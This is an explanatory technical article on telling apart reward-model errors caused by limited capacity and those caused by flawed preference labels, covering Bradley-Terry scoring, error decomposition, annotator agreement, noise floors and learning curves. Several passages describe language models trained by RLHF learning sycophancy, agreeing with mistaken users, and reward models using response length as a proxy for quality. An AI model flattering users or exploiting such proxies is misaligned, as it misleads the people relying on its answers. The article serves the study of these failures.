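# Diagnosing Whether Reward Model Failures Come From Capacity Limits or Flawed Labels

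## What is a reward model, and in what ways can it be wrong?

A reward model scores responses, and is meant to give better responses higher scores. Developers of AI language models use it as a stand-in for human judgement because no team of people could grade every answer a language model produces during training. They collect a limited number of judgements from people or other AI systems, train a reward model to predict them, and use its scores to guide the rest of the training. When the judgements come from people, this method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

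Reward models make mistakes, and the language model trained on their scores learns those mistakes too. The reward model may have been unable to learn the right rule, or it may have learned a wrong rule from flawed judgements in its training data. Both problems can produce the same wrong scores.

### From comparisons to scores

A reward model is trained on preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two responses, and a label that records which response a rater judged better. Raters find it easier to compare responses than to grade them. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a rater may not know whether an answer deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident about which of two answers is more accurate.

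Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, describe the usual construction. Developers take a language model that they have already fine-tuned on good example answers and add one linear layer, which turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Write that number as r(x, y), the score of response y to prompt x. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also use to rank sports teams, converts two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first response:

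P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which for one pair is −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)). If two responses score 2.0 and 0.5, the difference of 1.5 corresponds to a probability of about 0.82 that a rater prefers the first. The loss is 0.20 if the rater chose the first and 1.70 if the rater chose the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores closer together or reverses them.

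The formula uses only the difference between scores. Adding the same constant to the score of every response to a prompt changes nothing, so a score of 2.0 has no meaning alone. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that later training needs little more than the correct order of the responses. So it is reasonable to count a reward model as wrong about a pair when it ranks the worse response higher.

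Developers use the scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the language model. Both methods favour high-scoring responses, including those that the reward model has scored too high by mistake. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proved that a behaviour becomes more common under either method when it is over-represented among the high-scoring responses.

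### When the labels are wrong

The target preference is the judgement the developers want the reward model to reproduce. A label error is a recorded label that differs from the target preference. Label errors are random if they average out over similar pairs and systematic if they recur in one direction.

A rater who clicks the wrong button one time in ten makes random errors. *Residual Reward Models* (2025), a work on robot training, simulates such a rater by flipping 10% or 15% of correct labels, and compares this rater with one who is inconsistent only when two options are nearly equal. The Bradley-Terry formula already accounts for that inconsistency, because it gives each option a probability near one half when their scores are close. Random errors are harder to handle because they also occur on easy pairs, where no scoring rule can account for them.

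Real datasets contain many pairs of responses that are almost equally good. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, one user asks for help with an outdoor running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in, and the other asks what kind of program the user is looking for. When Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on the dataset, the average difference between the models' scores for these two responses was 0.003.

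Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is mistaken, is an example of systematic error. If raters prefer responses that agree with the user, their mistakes consistently favour the same kind of response, and a reward model that learns from them will score agreement above correction. Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a wrong suggestion from the user, in the style of "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Response length may also cause systematic error. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reviews evidence that longer responses are chosen disproportionately often in preference datasets, which lets a reward model use length as a proxy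 for quality.

More data helps with one kind of error and not with the other. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, spell out the condition. Disturbances that are independent across raters and centred on the target preference fade as labels accumulate. A persistent lean in one direction survives, even if every rater works alone. (The lean that concerns them, a shift in judgement among raters under prolonged distress, is so far a hypothesis with a plan for testing it.)

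In an experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained simple classifiers on two sets of flawed labels with the same accuracy. In one set, they had flipped correct labels at random. The other came from a weaker classifier, whose mistakes the new classifier could reproduce exactly. The new classifier became substantially more accurate than its labels when the mistakes were random, but barely improved on them when the mistakes were reproducible. The percentage of wrong labels is therefore a rather poor guide to the damage they will do.

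People usually report label quality as a percentage. Wang and colleagues cite agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among OpenAI's labellers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that noise in public preference datasets ranges from minor to nearly 50% and is concentrated on complex or ambiguous prompts. None of these figures separates random error from systematic error.

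### When the model is too limited

A capacity limit means that a given kind of reward model cannot represent or learn the right rule, no matter how many correct labels it is trained on. The term covers three problems.

The most familiar is too few parameters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a family of reward models trained on the same 26 million curated preference pairs. On the best-of-N part of RMB, a benchmark for reward models, average accuracy rose with each step in size:

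| Parameters (Qwen3 base) | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 68.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 72.1 |
| 4 billion | 74.9 |
| 8 billion | 76.2 |

A larger base model usually also brings more knowledge, so the gain need not come from size as such.

A reward model can also be wrong because it lacks knowledge or skill. Preference pairs teach it which answers people prefer, but they are a poor way to teach it chemistry or how to count. For that it depends on pretraining, the earlier stage in which the base model learned from large amounts of text. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) includes a small, hand-sorted sample of errors by DeepSeek-GRM-27B, a reward model that writes a critique before it scores. Most came from responses too complex for it to judge, from particular tasks such as counting and pattern matching, or from a lack of expert knowledge. In a few cases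 the annotator disagreed with the benchmark's label, so the sample included both model limitations and disputed labels.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) offers related evidence from language models used as judges without special training as reward models. A judge's accuracy was 15.5 percentage points lower on queries where the same model had been unable to improve a flawed response unaided.

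Reward models inherit biases as well as gaps from pretraining. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on two base models, Gemma and Llama, and finds that they differ in how highly they rank agency (roughly, achievement) and communion (roughly, fellowship). More preference data narrowed the difference. In one pair of models, the difference was still striking after more than 630,000 preferences, though their training method was designed to preserve much of the base model.

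The third problem is that the model's form may be unable to express the preference. Suppose raters prefer A to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60% of the time. Each preference has odds of 1.5, and the Bradley-Terry formula multiplies them, so it predicts that raters prefer A to C with odds of 2.25, or 69% of the time. If raters actually prefer C to A, the preferences run in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors, and no set of scores can put all three pairs in the right order. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) explains the limit by counting. Ten responses form 45 pairs, each with its own probability, but their scores supply only nine free numbers. A bigger network has the same problem if it still outputs a single score for each response. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes the General Preference Model, which can express circular preferences because it represents each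 response by a vector instead.

According to *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026), a scalar reward can fit the preferences exactly if and only if the log-odds sum to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Labels can meet this condition and still be wrong. For example, if labelers consistently favor familiar formats or concise answers, a scalar reward can represent that bias exactly, so the reward model fits its labels well but ranks some pairs in the wrong order.

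### Splitting the error into three parts

Let R(f) be the rate at which a rule f disagrees with the target preference. The split compares three rules:

- f_n is the reward model as trained, on n preference pairs.
- f_H is the best model of its class for the label distribution, meaning the one that training would approach with unlimited labels of the same kind.
- f_lab is the rule that fits the label distribution perfectly. For every pair, it picks the response that raters choose more often.

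Then

R(f_n) = [R(f_n) − R(f_H)] + [R(f_H) − R(f_lab)] + R(f_lab).

The equation is true by construction, since the middle quantities cancel. It is useful because it separates three kinds of error. The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from training on a finite sample and, in practice, from stopping training before the best fit is reached. The second is the approximation error, which comes from the limits of the model class. The last term is the label error, which here means the part that would mislead even a perfect learner.

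The basis for f_H is a result from *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) proved that minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over the whole label distribution brings the model's probabilities as close to the label probabilities as its class allows, measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence. The target preference affects the outcome only to the extent that the labels reflect it.

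Random label error largely drops out of the last term. If raters flip one label in ten at random, they still choose the better response more often than the worse one, and f_lab still scores it higher. The flips increase the estimation error instead, because the model needs more pairs to average them out. The definition of H has to include the pretrained starting point and the training method as well as the architecture, so that missing knowledge counts as a capacity limit.

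In a hypothetical example, the trained model disagrees with the target preference on 25% of pairs, the best model of its class on 20%, and the rule that fits the labels perfectly on 12%. The estimation error is then 5 percentage points, the approximation error 8, and the label error 12. Nearly half of the disagreement would remain even if the model fit the same labels perfectly.

Next, set R(f_H) at 9% and leave the other two figures alone.

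| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, R(f_n) | 25% | 25% |
| Best model of its class, R(f_H) | 20% | 9% |
| Perfect fit to the labels, R(f_lab) | 12% | 12% |
| Estimation error | 5 points | 16 points |
| Approximation error | 8 points | −3 points |
| Label error | 12 points | 12 points |

The approximation error is now negative, meaning that the limited model agrees with the target preference more often than a perfect copy of the labels would. This can happen when the bias in the labels depends on a cue that the model cannot detect. Suppose raters choose wrongly on 12% of pairs because one response contains impressive but irrelevant citations. A model that cannot recognise such citations applies the general rule it learned from the other pairs and gets two-thirds of these pairs right, so it is wrong on only 4% of all pairs for this reason. If its limits cause errors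 on another 5%, its total error is 9%. A larger model of the same kind, with enough data, would learn to recognise the citations and reproduce the raters' bias, giving it an error of 12%.

In the three-way split, the approximation term can be negative because f_H is the best fit to the labels, while R measures it against the target preference. Textbook versions of the split do not allow for this. For example, *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) bounds the error of a deep reward model by a finite-sample term and an approximation term. It assumes that the labels come from the true reward, so there is no label term and the approximation term cannot be negative.

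A reward model's inability to fit wrong labels can be an advantage in theory. *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) proves, for squared loss, that a model trained on flawed labels can be more accurate than those labels by at least its "misfit", the amount by which it fails to fit them. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the result to cross-entropy in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*. The conditions are demanding. The model class must contain the target rule and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two models in the class is also in the class. The cross-entropy version also reverses the usual direction of the training objective. The theorems don't show how often real reward models benefit in this way.

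Larger models do not always copy mistakes more faithfully. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, larger models reproduced the errors of their weaker labeller less often than smaller ones did. Size also seems to affect how well a model withstands random error. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) describes reward models trained on HH-RLHF with a growing share of the labels swapped at random. For DeBERTa, the smaller of two models, swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average gap between chosen and rejected scores. For Gemma-2-2B, it took about 33%. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, the three terms are clearly not independent quantities that developers can repair one at a time, because changing the model can change how much harm the same labels do.

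The distinction matters because a capacity limit calls for a better model, while systematic label error calls for better labels. A developer who mistakes label error for a capacity limit may pay for a larger model that learns the raters' bias more exactly. One who makes the opposite mistake has experts check labels that were already correct. The sycophancy result shows how easily a developer could confuse the two. Shapira and colleagues attribute sycophancy to the preferences in the data rather than to a failure of reward modelling, but their theory assumes unlimited data and capacity, which leaves label error as the only possible cause. The reward models they tested had limited data and capacity. As they acknowledge, a reward model can favour a correction only if it can recognise that the correction is accurate, so a model that lacks the relevant fact may prefer the response that agrees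 with the user, whatever its raters thought.

Length raises the same difficulty. In *Aligning to Illusions*, a reward model trained with half of its labels swapped, which leaves no information in them, still produced scores that correlated with length (0.39), so a bias toward long answers need not come from the raters. Scoring longer answers higher is also not always an error. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two attempts to remove the link between length and reward. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters had favoured the longer response. Some failures come from neither capacity limits nor flawed labels, such as those that arise when the reward model scores unfamiliar kinds of response or when a pair has no single right answer.

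## Why does accuracy on held-out comparisons not reveal the cause?

Developers usually test a reward model on held-out comparisons, which are preference pairs set aside before training. Held-out accuracy is the share of these pairs on which the model scores the rater's chosen response higher. It measures agreement with the recorded labels, but developers want to know how often the model agrees with the target preference.

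The test labels usually come from the same source as the training labels, so they contain the same systematic errors. In the earlier example, irrelevant citations mislead the raters on 12% of pairs, in the test set as well as the training set. A developer who went by held-out accuracy would therefore choose a reward model that reproduces the raters' bias perfectly, which scores 100%, over one that always picks the better response, which scores 88%.

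*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) compares the labels of Anthropic's researchers, its crowdworkers and a reward model on 320 test samples. The model agreed best with the crowdworkers, whose choices it had learned to predict. The researchers also wrote their own comparisons as an independent check. The model failed on some in which the better answer was honest but unhelpful and the worse one was well written but subtly incorrect. Labels from crowdworkers who overlooked such mistakes could have caused these failures. But the researchers had written the bad answers themselves, and the model had trained only on text generated by language models, so unfamiliar text may also explain the failures.

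### How random flips lower the score

Random errors in the test labels also distort the score. Let A be the model's accuracy against the target preference, and suppose that raters flip the correct label with probability e, regardless of whether the model is right. The model then matches the recorded label in two situations. Either the model and the label are both right, which has probability A(1 − e), or they are both wrong, which has probability (1 − A)e. With only two responses to choose from, a wrong model and a wrong label always pick the same one. So

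observed accuracy = A(1 − e) + (1 − A)e.

A model that is 90% accurate, tested on labels with 20% flipped, scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. A model that is 74% accurate gets the same score on clean labels. The score alone is compatible with anything from a mediocre model to a perfect one:

| Share of test labels flipped | True accuracy of a model that scores 74% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 74% |
| 10% | 80% |
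| 20% | 90% |
| 26% | 100% |

Flipped labels also make improvements look smaller. With 20% of labels flipped, when true accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, measured accuracy rises only from 68% to 74%.

A developer who knew e could solve the equation for A if the flips were independent of the model's mistakes. If the two are related, the same model accuracy and the same share of wrong labels can give very different scores. With a 90% accurate model and 20% wrong labels, the observed accuracy is 70% if none of the model's mistakes fall on mislabelled pairs, and 90% if they all do. A model that learned from the same raters probably shares some of their mistakes, which raises its score.

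### What annotator agreement implies

Developers rarely know e, so they often estimate it from how often annotators agree. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) puts typical agreement between human annotators at 60–75%. Quan (2024), in *DMoERM*, infers from the same range that preference datasets contain at least 25% noise. Two annotators disagree when either one makes a mistake, so their disagreement rate is usually higher than the error rate of each. A reward model's accuracy can therefore exceed the agreement rate.

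If two annotators err independently at rate e, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − e)² + e². If they agree 70% of the time, e is about 0.18. A perfect model matches a single annotator's label whenever that annotator is right, which is about 82% of the time.

| Agreement between two annotators | Error rate of each | Score of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
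| 60% | 28% | 72% |
| 70% | 18% | 82% |
| 75% | 15% | 85% |

Coste and colleagues mislabelled 25% of their training pairs to simulate a disagreement rate of about 25%. But two annotators who each err independently on 25% of pairs would disagree on 37.5% of them. On the same assumption, flipping about 15% of the labels would have been enough.

The calculation wrongly treats all pairs as equally hard. Suppose the annotators are always right on half of the pairs and guess at random on the rest. They agree on 75% of pairs, but each is wrong on 25%, so a perfect model scores 75% rather than 85%. This is the worst case for independent annotators who are right at least half the time on every pair. An agreement rate of 70% therefore puts the ceiling somewhere between 70% and 82%, and Quan's reading is correct only if the ceiling is at the bottom of that range.

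*SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared task on story similarity, applies this kind of inference to real labels. Annotators disagreed on 406 of 1,237 items. After correcting for position bias, the organisers estimated that each annotator was 78% accurate, and that a label that two annotators agreed on was right almost 92% of the time. They state that they assume annotators are interchangeable and all items are equally difficult.

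Agreement also depends on the instructions annotators receive and the number of options they choose from. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), better instructions raised the share of comparisons on which three annotators did not contradict one another from 0.63 to 0.75. *Whose Gold?* (2026) finds that two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items in a dataset labeled on a five-point scale. The two-choice formula has no solution for a disagreement rate that high.

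People sometimes disagree with their own earlier judgments. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. If errors were independent between sessions, the error rate in each session was 20%. A retest can detect only errors that vary from day to day, because a lasting bias affects both sessions.

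### When annotators make the same mistakes

Shared errors can make bad labels look reliable. Suppose an irrelevant cue, such as length, leads both annotators toward the worse response on 20% of pairs. Each also misclicks on 5% of all pairs, independently of the other. They agree 90.5% of the time, so the formula gives an error rate of 5%, but 23% of their labels are wrong. A perfect model would score 77% against these labels. A model that the cue misled on the same 20% of pairs, and that was right on the rest, would score 95% despite a true accuracy of 80%.

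*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2021) proves a weaker result that allows for shared errors. If, when one annotator is right, the others are no less likely to be right, then the annotators' average accuracy is at most about the square root of their average agreement. At 70% agreement, average accuracy is at most about 84%. Low agreement can therefore show that labels are bad, but high agreement cannot show that they are good, because it doesn't set a minimum on accuracy.

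The problem especially matters when language models supply the labels. *TaP* (2025) reports that language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of 300 sampled pairs, compared with almost 80% for human annotators. If their errors were independent, the models would have an error rate of about 5% and the humans about 11%. But models often share training data, and *JABER* (2026) lists length, presentation order and a preference for their own outputs among the influences that can lead them to the same wrong answer. Its method for checking labels therefore treats correct labels and shared bias as competing explanations for agreement, and updates the probability of each as new judgements come in.

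Knowing each annotator's accuracy does not solve the problem. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three automated annotators, two of which share training data and prompt templates. A standard method that assumes independence treats those two annotators' matching labels as separate evidence, so it chooses the wrong label even with the correct accuracy figures for all three.

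*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) considers two models that judge false claims, with error rates of 10% and 5%. They make the same mistake on 0.5% of claims if their errors are independent, and on up to 5% if they are not. The paper finds that correlation often adds little overlap compared with the amount expected by chance. That is somewhat reassuring, but the comparison requires known correct answers, which preference data lacks.

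*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that annotators' inconsistencies in two RLHF datasets leaned in particular directions instead of averaging out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority judgement about harm for 18.6% of prompts. One precaution is to combine label sources that are likely to make different mistakes, such as people and language models, as *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends.

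### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor, or Bayes error, is the lowest rate of disagreement with the recorded labels that any model could reach. The 90% accurate model in the example has a held-out error of 26%, and the noise floor is 20%, so even a perfect model would score only 6 percentage points higher.

The most direct way to estimate the noise floor is to have several people label each pair. Let p be the probability that a rater prefers the first response. The best possible prediction is the majority choice, which is wrong with probability min(p, 1 − p), and the noise floor is the average of this error rate over all pairs. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (Ishida, Yamane and colleagues, 2022) estimates p from the share of labels on each side. The method needs neither a trained model nor the text of the responses.

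With few labels per pair, the estimate is too low on average. If p is 0.8, the true value for that pair is 0.20. Two raters will agree 68% of the time, which gives an estimate of 0, and disagree 32% of the time, which gives 0.5, so the average estimate is 0.16. With a single label, the estimate is always zero.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, proved that the estimate is never too high on average if the labels are independent draws from the right distribution. Their bound on the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of labels per item when raters clearly favour one option, but only in inverse proportion to its square root when raters are evenly split. For a two-class version of CIFAR-10, an image dataset with about 50 labels per image, the shortfall is at most 0.3 percentage points.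 Preference data is harder because it has many near-ties and far fewer labels per pair. The dataset in *Whose Gold?* has four labels per pair, two from crowdworkers and two from experts.

The repeated labels also have to come from the same procedure as the test labels. Ishida and colleagues found an image classifier whose error on CIFAR-10 was below the estimated floor, which should be impossible. The original labellers had only filtered out wrongly labelled images, whereas the people who supplied the repeated labels had to choose a class for each image from a shrunken version. Their task was harder, so they disagreed more. When Ishida and colleagues scored the classifier against labels from the harder task, its error was at or slightly above the floor. A developer who collects repeated preference labels with new instructions or different raters could make the same mistake.

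Replacing the raters with a language model's stated confidence is also risky. Ushio and colleagues show that even perfectly calibrated probabilities can give a badly wrong floor. If the first response is better in half of all pairs, a model that always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated, but the estimated floor is 50% no matter how clear the individual pairs are. They prove that isotonic calibration, a standard correction, gives a consistent estimate if the original probabilities rank the examples correctly.

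Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. In *Automatic Feasibility Study via Data Quality Analysis for ML*, Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) estimate the noise floor from such data with Snoopy, a tool for checking whether a target accuracy is realistic before training a model. Snoopy converts each example into a vector, finds its nearest neighbour and records how often the two labels differ. With unlimited data, the neighbour is so similar that its label serves as a second label for the same example. If R is the rate at which the labels differ, a 1967 result by Cover and Hart places the two-class noise floor between R / (1 + √(1 − 2R)) and R. For R = 30%, the range is 18% to 30%, the same as for two independent annotators who disagree 30% of the time.

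Snoopy computes a lower limit on error for many vector representations and reports the smallest result. That result can still be too high if there are too few examples, because the nearest neighbour may not be very similar, or if the vectors omit information that matters for the label. Such omissions could be a serious problem for preference pairs. Vectors that capture the topic of two responses but not which one is factually correct would place pairs with opposite labels side by side. A developer would then mistake missing knowledge, which is a capacity limit, for noise in the labels. Renggli and colleagues tested Snoopy on image and text classification, where good vectors are easier to find.

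Automated label checkers have a similar weakness, since they use a model's predictions to decide which labels look wrong. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* reports results from one such checker, Cleanlab, which flagged 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF but fewer than 4% in another human-labelled dataset, HelpSteer. Some of the flagged labels may be correct, but the underlying model could not predict them.

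Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, separate noise from model error in a different setting. They predict an evaluator's overall rating from ratings of particular aspects, such as a hotel's location and cleanliness. They assume only that a better aspect rating never lowers the overall one. Their irreducible error is the smallest squared error that any rule satisfying this assumption can achieve when fitted to the test set itself. They subtract it from the model's test error and call the remainder reducible.

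On Tripadvisor reviews from 2019, linear regression had a test error of 0.245 and the proposed method had 0.217, an improvement of about 12%. The irreducible error was 0.204, so the reducible error fell from 0.041 to 0.013, or by 69%. By this measure, most of the remaining error was noise, and comparing only total error made a large difference between the two models look small.

The split is only approximate, because a rule fitted to the test set also fits some of its noise, which makes the estimated irreducible error too low. Kitch and Shah describe the resulting bias in the reducible error as negative, but it should be positive, since the reducible error is what remains after the irreducible error is subtracted. Their conclusion that the measure understates their method's relative advantage is still right, because the same excess is added to both models. The approach also depends on restricting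 the set of rules, since a large neural network could fit nearly every test label and bring the estimated irreducible error close to zero. But anything the aspect ratings leave out, such as a noisy street, counts as irreducible even if a model that read the full review could use it.

These estimates all measure how predictable the labels are, so they miss systematic errors. In the example of the two annotators misled by length, the noise floor is 5%, although 23% of the labels are wrong. Kitch and Shah also measured irreducible error in reviews of scientific papers and found 0.32 for GPT-4o and 1.25 for human reviewers. GPT-4o turned aspect scores into overall ratings more consistently, but this does not make its ratings more accurate.

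Test labels from a separate source can reveal errors that the training labels share with an ordinary test set. For *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025), three doctoral students specialising in language processing relabelled 50 of the items that the ten best models most often got wrong on the benchmark RewardBench. Their majority vote agreed with the benchmark's label 98% of the time, so the models were almost certainly wrong on these items. But this does not show whether capacity limits or flawed training labels caused the mistakes.

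## What does a learning curve show?

A learning curve plots a model's error against the amount of training data, with the model held fixed. It can help narrow down why a reward model is wrong, which a single accuracy score cannot do. Developers might train the same reward model on 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 preference pairs and test each version on the same held-out pairs. If the error is still falling at the largest size, some of it is estimation error, which comes from having too little data, and more labels of the same kind should help. If the curve has levelled off, the remaining error comes from the model's limits, the labels, or both.

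### Raising capacity until the error stops falling

Cortes, Jackel and Chiang (1994), in *Limits on Learning Machine Accuracy Imposed by Data Quality*, proposed a way to separate the two:

1. Train a model of fixed capacity, and measure its error on the training set and on a separate test set.
2. Average the two errors. This estimates the model's limiting error, which is the error it would reach with unlimited data.
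3. Repeat with models of higher capacity until the limiting error stops falling. The remainder is the limit set by the data.

The second step works because the two errors approach the same value from opposite sides. With few examples, a model can fit almost all of them, noise included, so its training error is too low and its test error too high. As examples accumulate, it can no longer fit them all. The training error rises, the test error falls, and they converge. Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, describe this with two formulas, where n is the number of training examples and e the limiting error:

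test error = e + u/n^α

training error = e − v/n^β

If u = v and α = β, the extra terms cancel and the average is exactly e. Calculations from statistical physics support this symmetry for simple classifiers. If only the exponents match, a weighted average still gives e.

The 1994 paper applied the method to AT&T's long-distance telephone network. Each of 16,325 examples recorded three weeks of transmission errors on one path, and its label recorded whether serious trouble followed within a week. A third of the examples were labelled "trouble", so a model that always predicted "no trouble" would be wrong 33% of the time. A linear classifier had a training error of 28% and a test error of 32%, which gives an estimated limiting error of 30%. Among neural networks with one hidden layer, the one with five hidden units had the lowest test error, 29%. Larger networks had higher test errors because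 they fitted noise, but their limiting error kept falling until it levelled off at 24% with around 30 hidden units. For a second kind of model, which classifies examples by comparing them with stored prototypes, the limiting error levelled off at 25%.

Cortes and colleagues concluded that no model, however large, could get much below 25% error on this data. The agreement between two very different models supports this conclusion. But both models received daily averages instead of the original 15-minute readings, so any useful detail lost in the averaging counts towards the 25%. A limit set by the data can therefore come from missing information as well as wrong labels.

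Averaging the training and held-out errors fails for modern networks because they can memorise their training labels. The reward model in the earlier example has a held-out error of 26% on labels with 20% flipped. If it has memorised its training set, its training error is zero and the average is 13%, which is below the 20% error that even a perfect model would get. The 1994 method avoids this by using training sets too large for the model to fit perfectly.

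Developers often train reward models for only one pass over the data, as in *Aligning to Illusions*, which gives the models less opportunity to memorise it. But if developers record the training error as each pair comes up, the model has not yet seen that pair, so this error is another estimate of the test error. Averaging the two brings the estimate no closer to the limiting error. The third step still makes sense if developers estimate each model's limiting error another way, usually by extrapolating its test error.

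### Which part of the curve each cause changes

A formula from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), a DeepMind paper on how to divide a computing budget between model size and data, combines both kinds of scaling:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The test loss can be modeled as L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b, where N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the loss of a perfect predictor. A/N^a is the loss added because a model with N parameters cannot represent that predictor, and B/D^b is the loss added by training on limited data in a single pass. For language models that predict text, the fitted exponents were a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, so doubling the data reduces B/D^b by about 18%. A reward model would need its own fit, with D counted in preference pairs.

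The formula resembles the three-way split of a reward model's error, but it measures everything against the recorded labels, so E is a noise floor, not the label error. When labels are partly random, even a model that predicts the exact probability of each label has some loss. With 20% of labels flipped at random, that loss is 0.50 per pair.

A learning curve for one model levels off at an error of E + A/N^a, which combines the effects of noise and limited capacity. Developers have to compare several model sizes to separate the two. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) does this for probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal state. Probes on all seven model sizes were close to guessing when trained on few labels, but with many labels they levelled off, at lower error on larger models. If larger reward models also level off at lower error, at least part of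 the smaller model's remaining error came from limited capacity.

| Cause | Effect on the fitted formula |
|---|---|
| Too few parameters | A/N^a is large |
| Too few labels | B/D^b is large |
| Random errors in the training labels | B/D^b grows |
| Random errors in the test labels | E grows |
| Systematic errors in the training labels only | E grows |
| The same systematic errors in training and test labels | No visible effect |
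| Preferences that no single score can express | E grows |

Random errors in the training labels act like a loss of data. According to *Scaling Laws Revisited* (Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman, 2025), D labels with a share η flipped at random are equivalent to about D(1 − 2η)² clean ones. For example, 100,000 pairs are equivalent to about 36,000 clean pairs if 20% are flipped, and only 16,000 if 30% are flipped. The formula comes from learning theory and assumes that every label is equally likely to be flipped. The experiments in the paper used corrupted text for translation and language modelling, so the formula is only a rough guide for preference labels.

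E can also include error from a capacity limit. The term A/N^a shrinks to zero as N grows, so any error that a bigger network of the same form cannot remove, such as error from circular preferences, ends up in E. A developer who read E as pure noise would mistake this limit of the model for rater error.

A learning curve does not reveal systematic errors that occur in both the training and the test labels. In the earlier example, the reward model's held-out error falls as it learns the raters' tendency to favor irrelevant citations, so the curve could look the same as it would for a model trained and tested on correct labels. Error measured against the target preference might even rise with more data, if the model learns the general rule first and this tendency later. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite evidence from other kinds of supervised learning that a larger dataset does not reliably stop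 a model from amplifying bias.

### Extrapolating to the floor

Developers seldom have enough data to see a curve level off completely, so they estimate where it will. Suppose a reward model's error is 34% on 10,000 pairs, 31% on 20,000 and 29.5% on 40,000. The first doubling removed 3 percentage points and the second removed 1.5. If the curve follows the formula, each doubling shrinks the gap to the floor by the same factor, so the improvements also shrink by that factor, which here is one half. Further doublings would remove 0.75 points, then 0.375, and so on, for a total of 1.5, which puts the floor at 28%.

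For any three errors at successive doublings, with improvements d₁ and then d₂,

floor = last error − d₂² / (d₁ − d₂).

The result depends heavily on the last measurement:

| Last error | Second improvement | Implied floor |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 point | 29.5% |
| 29.5% | 1.5 points | 28% |
| 29% | 2 points | 25% |
| 28.5% | 2.5 points | 16% |
| 28% | 3 points | none |

With an error of 30%, more labels would be almost useless, but with an error of 29%, they could eventually remove another 4 percentage points. This one-point difference is about the size of ordinary measurement error. The HH-RLHF test set has 8,552 pairs, which gives a standard error of about 0.5 points for a model with a true error of 30%. Testing every version of the model on the same pairs cancels some of this noise, but retraining with a different random seed adds more.

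Extra data points do not always make an estimate of irreducible error reliable. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) repeatedly fitted scaling laws to small language models, using 128 training runs at each of four sizes. The fits agreed closely near the data, but their estimates of the irreducible error varied widely. They conclude that these estimates are unreliable until the curve begins to flatten.

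The choice of floor can reverse a conclusion. When Lourie and colleagues compared two language model designs, one eventually won if each design had its own floor, but the other stayed ahead if both shared one. They also found that poor tuning can hide a scaling law. When they tried only 4 settings of the training parameters at each size, no regular curve appeared, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. These experiments were on text prediction, but poor tuning could also distort a reward model's curve, and a developer might mistake the result for a capacity limit.

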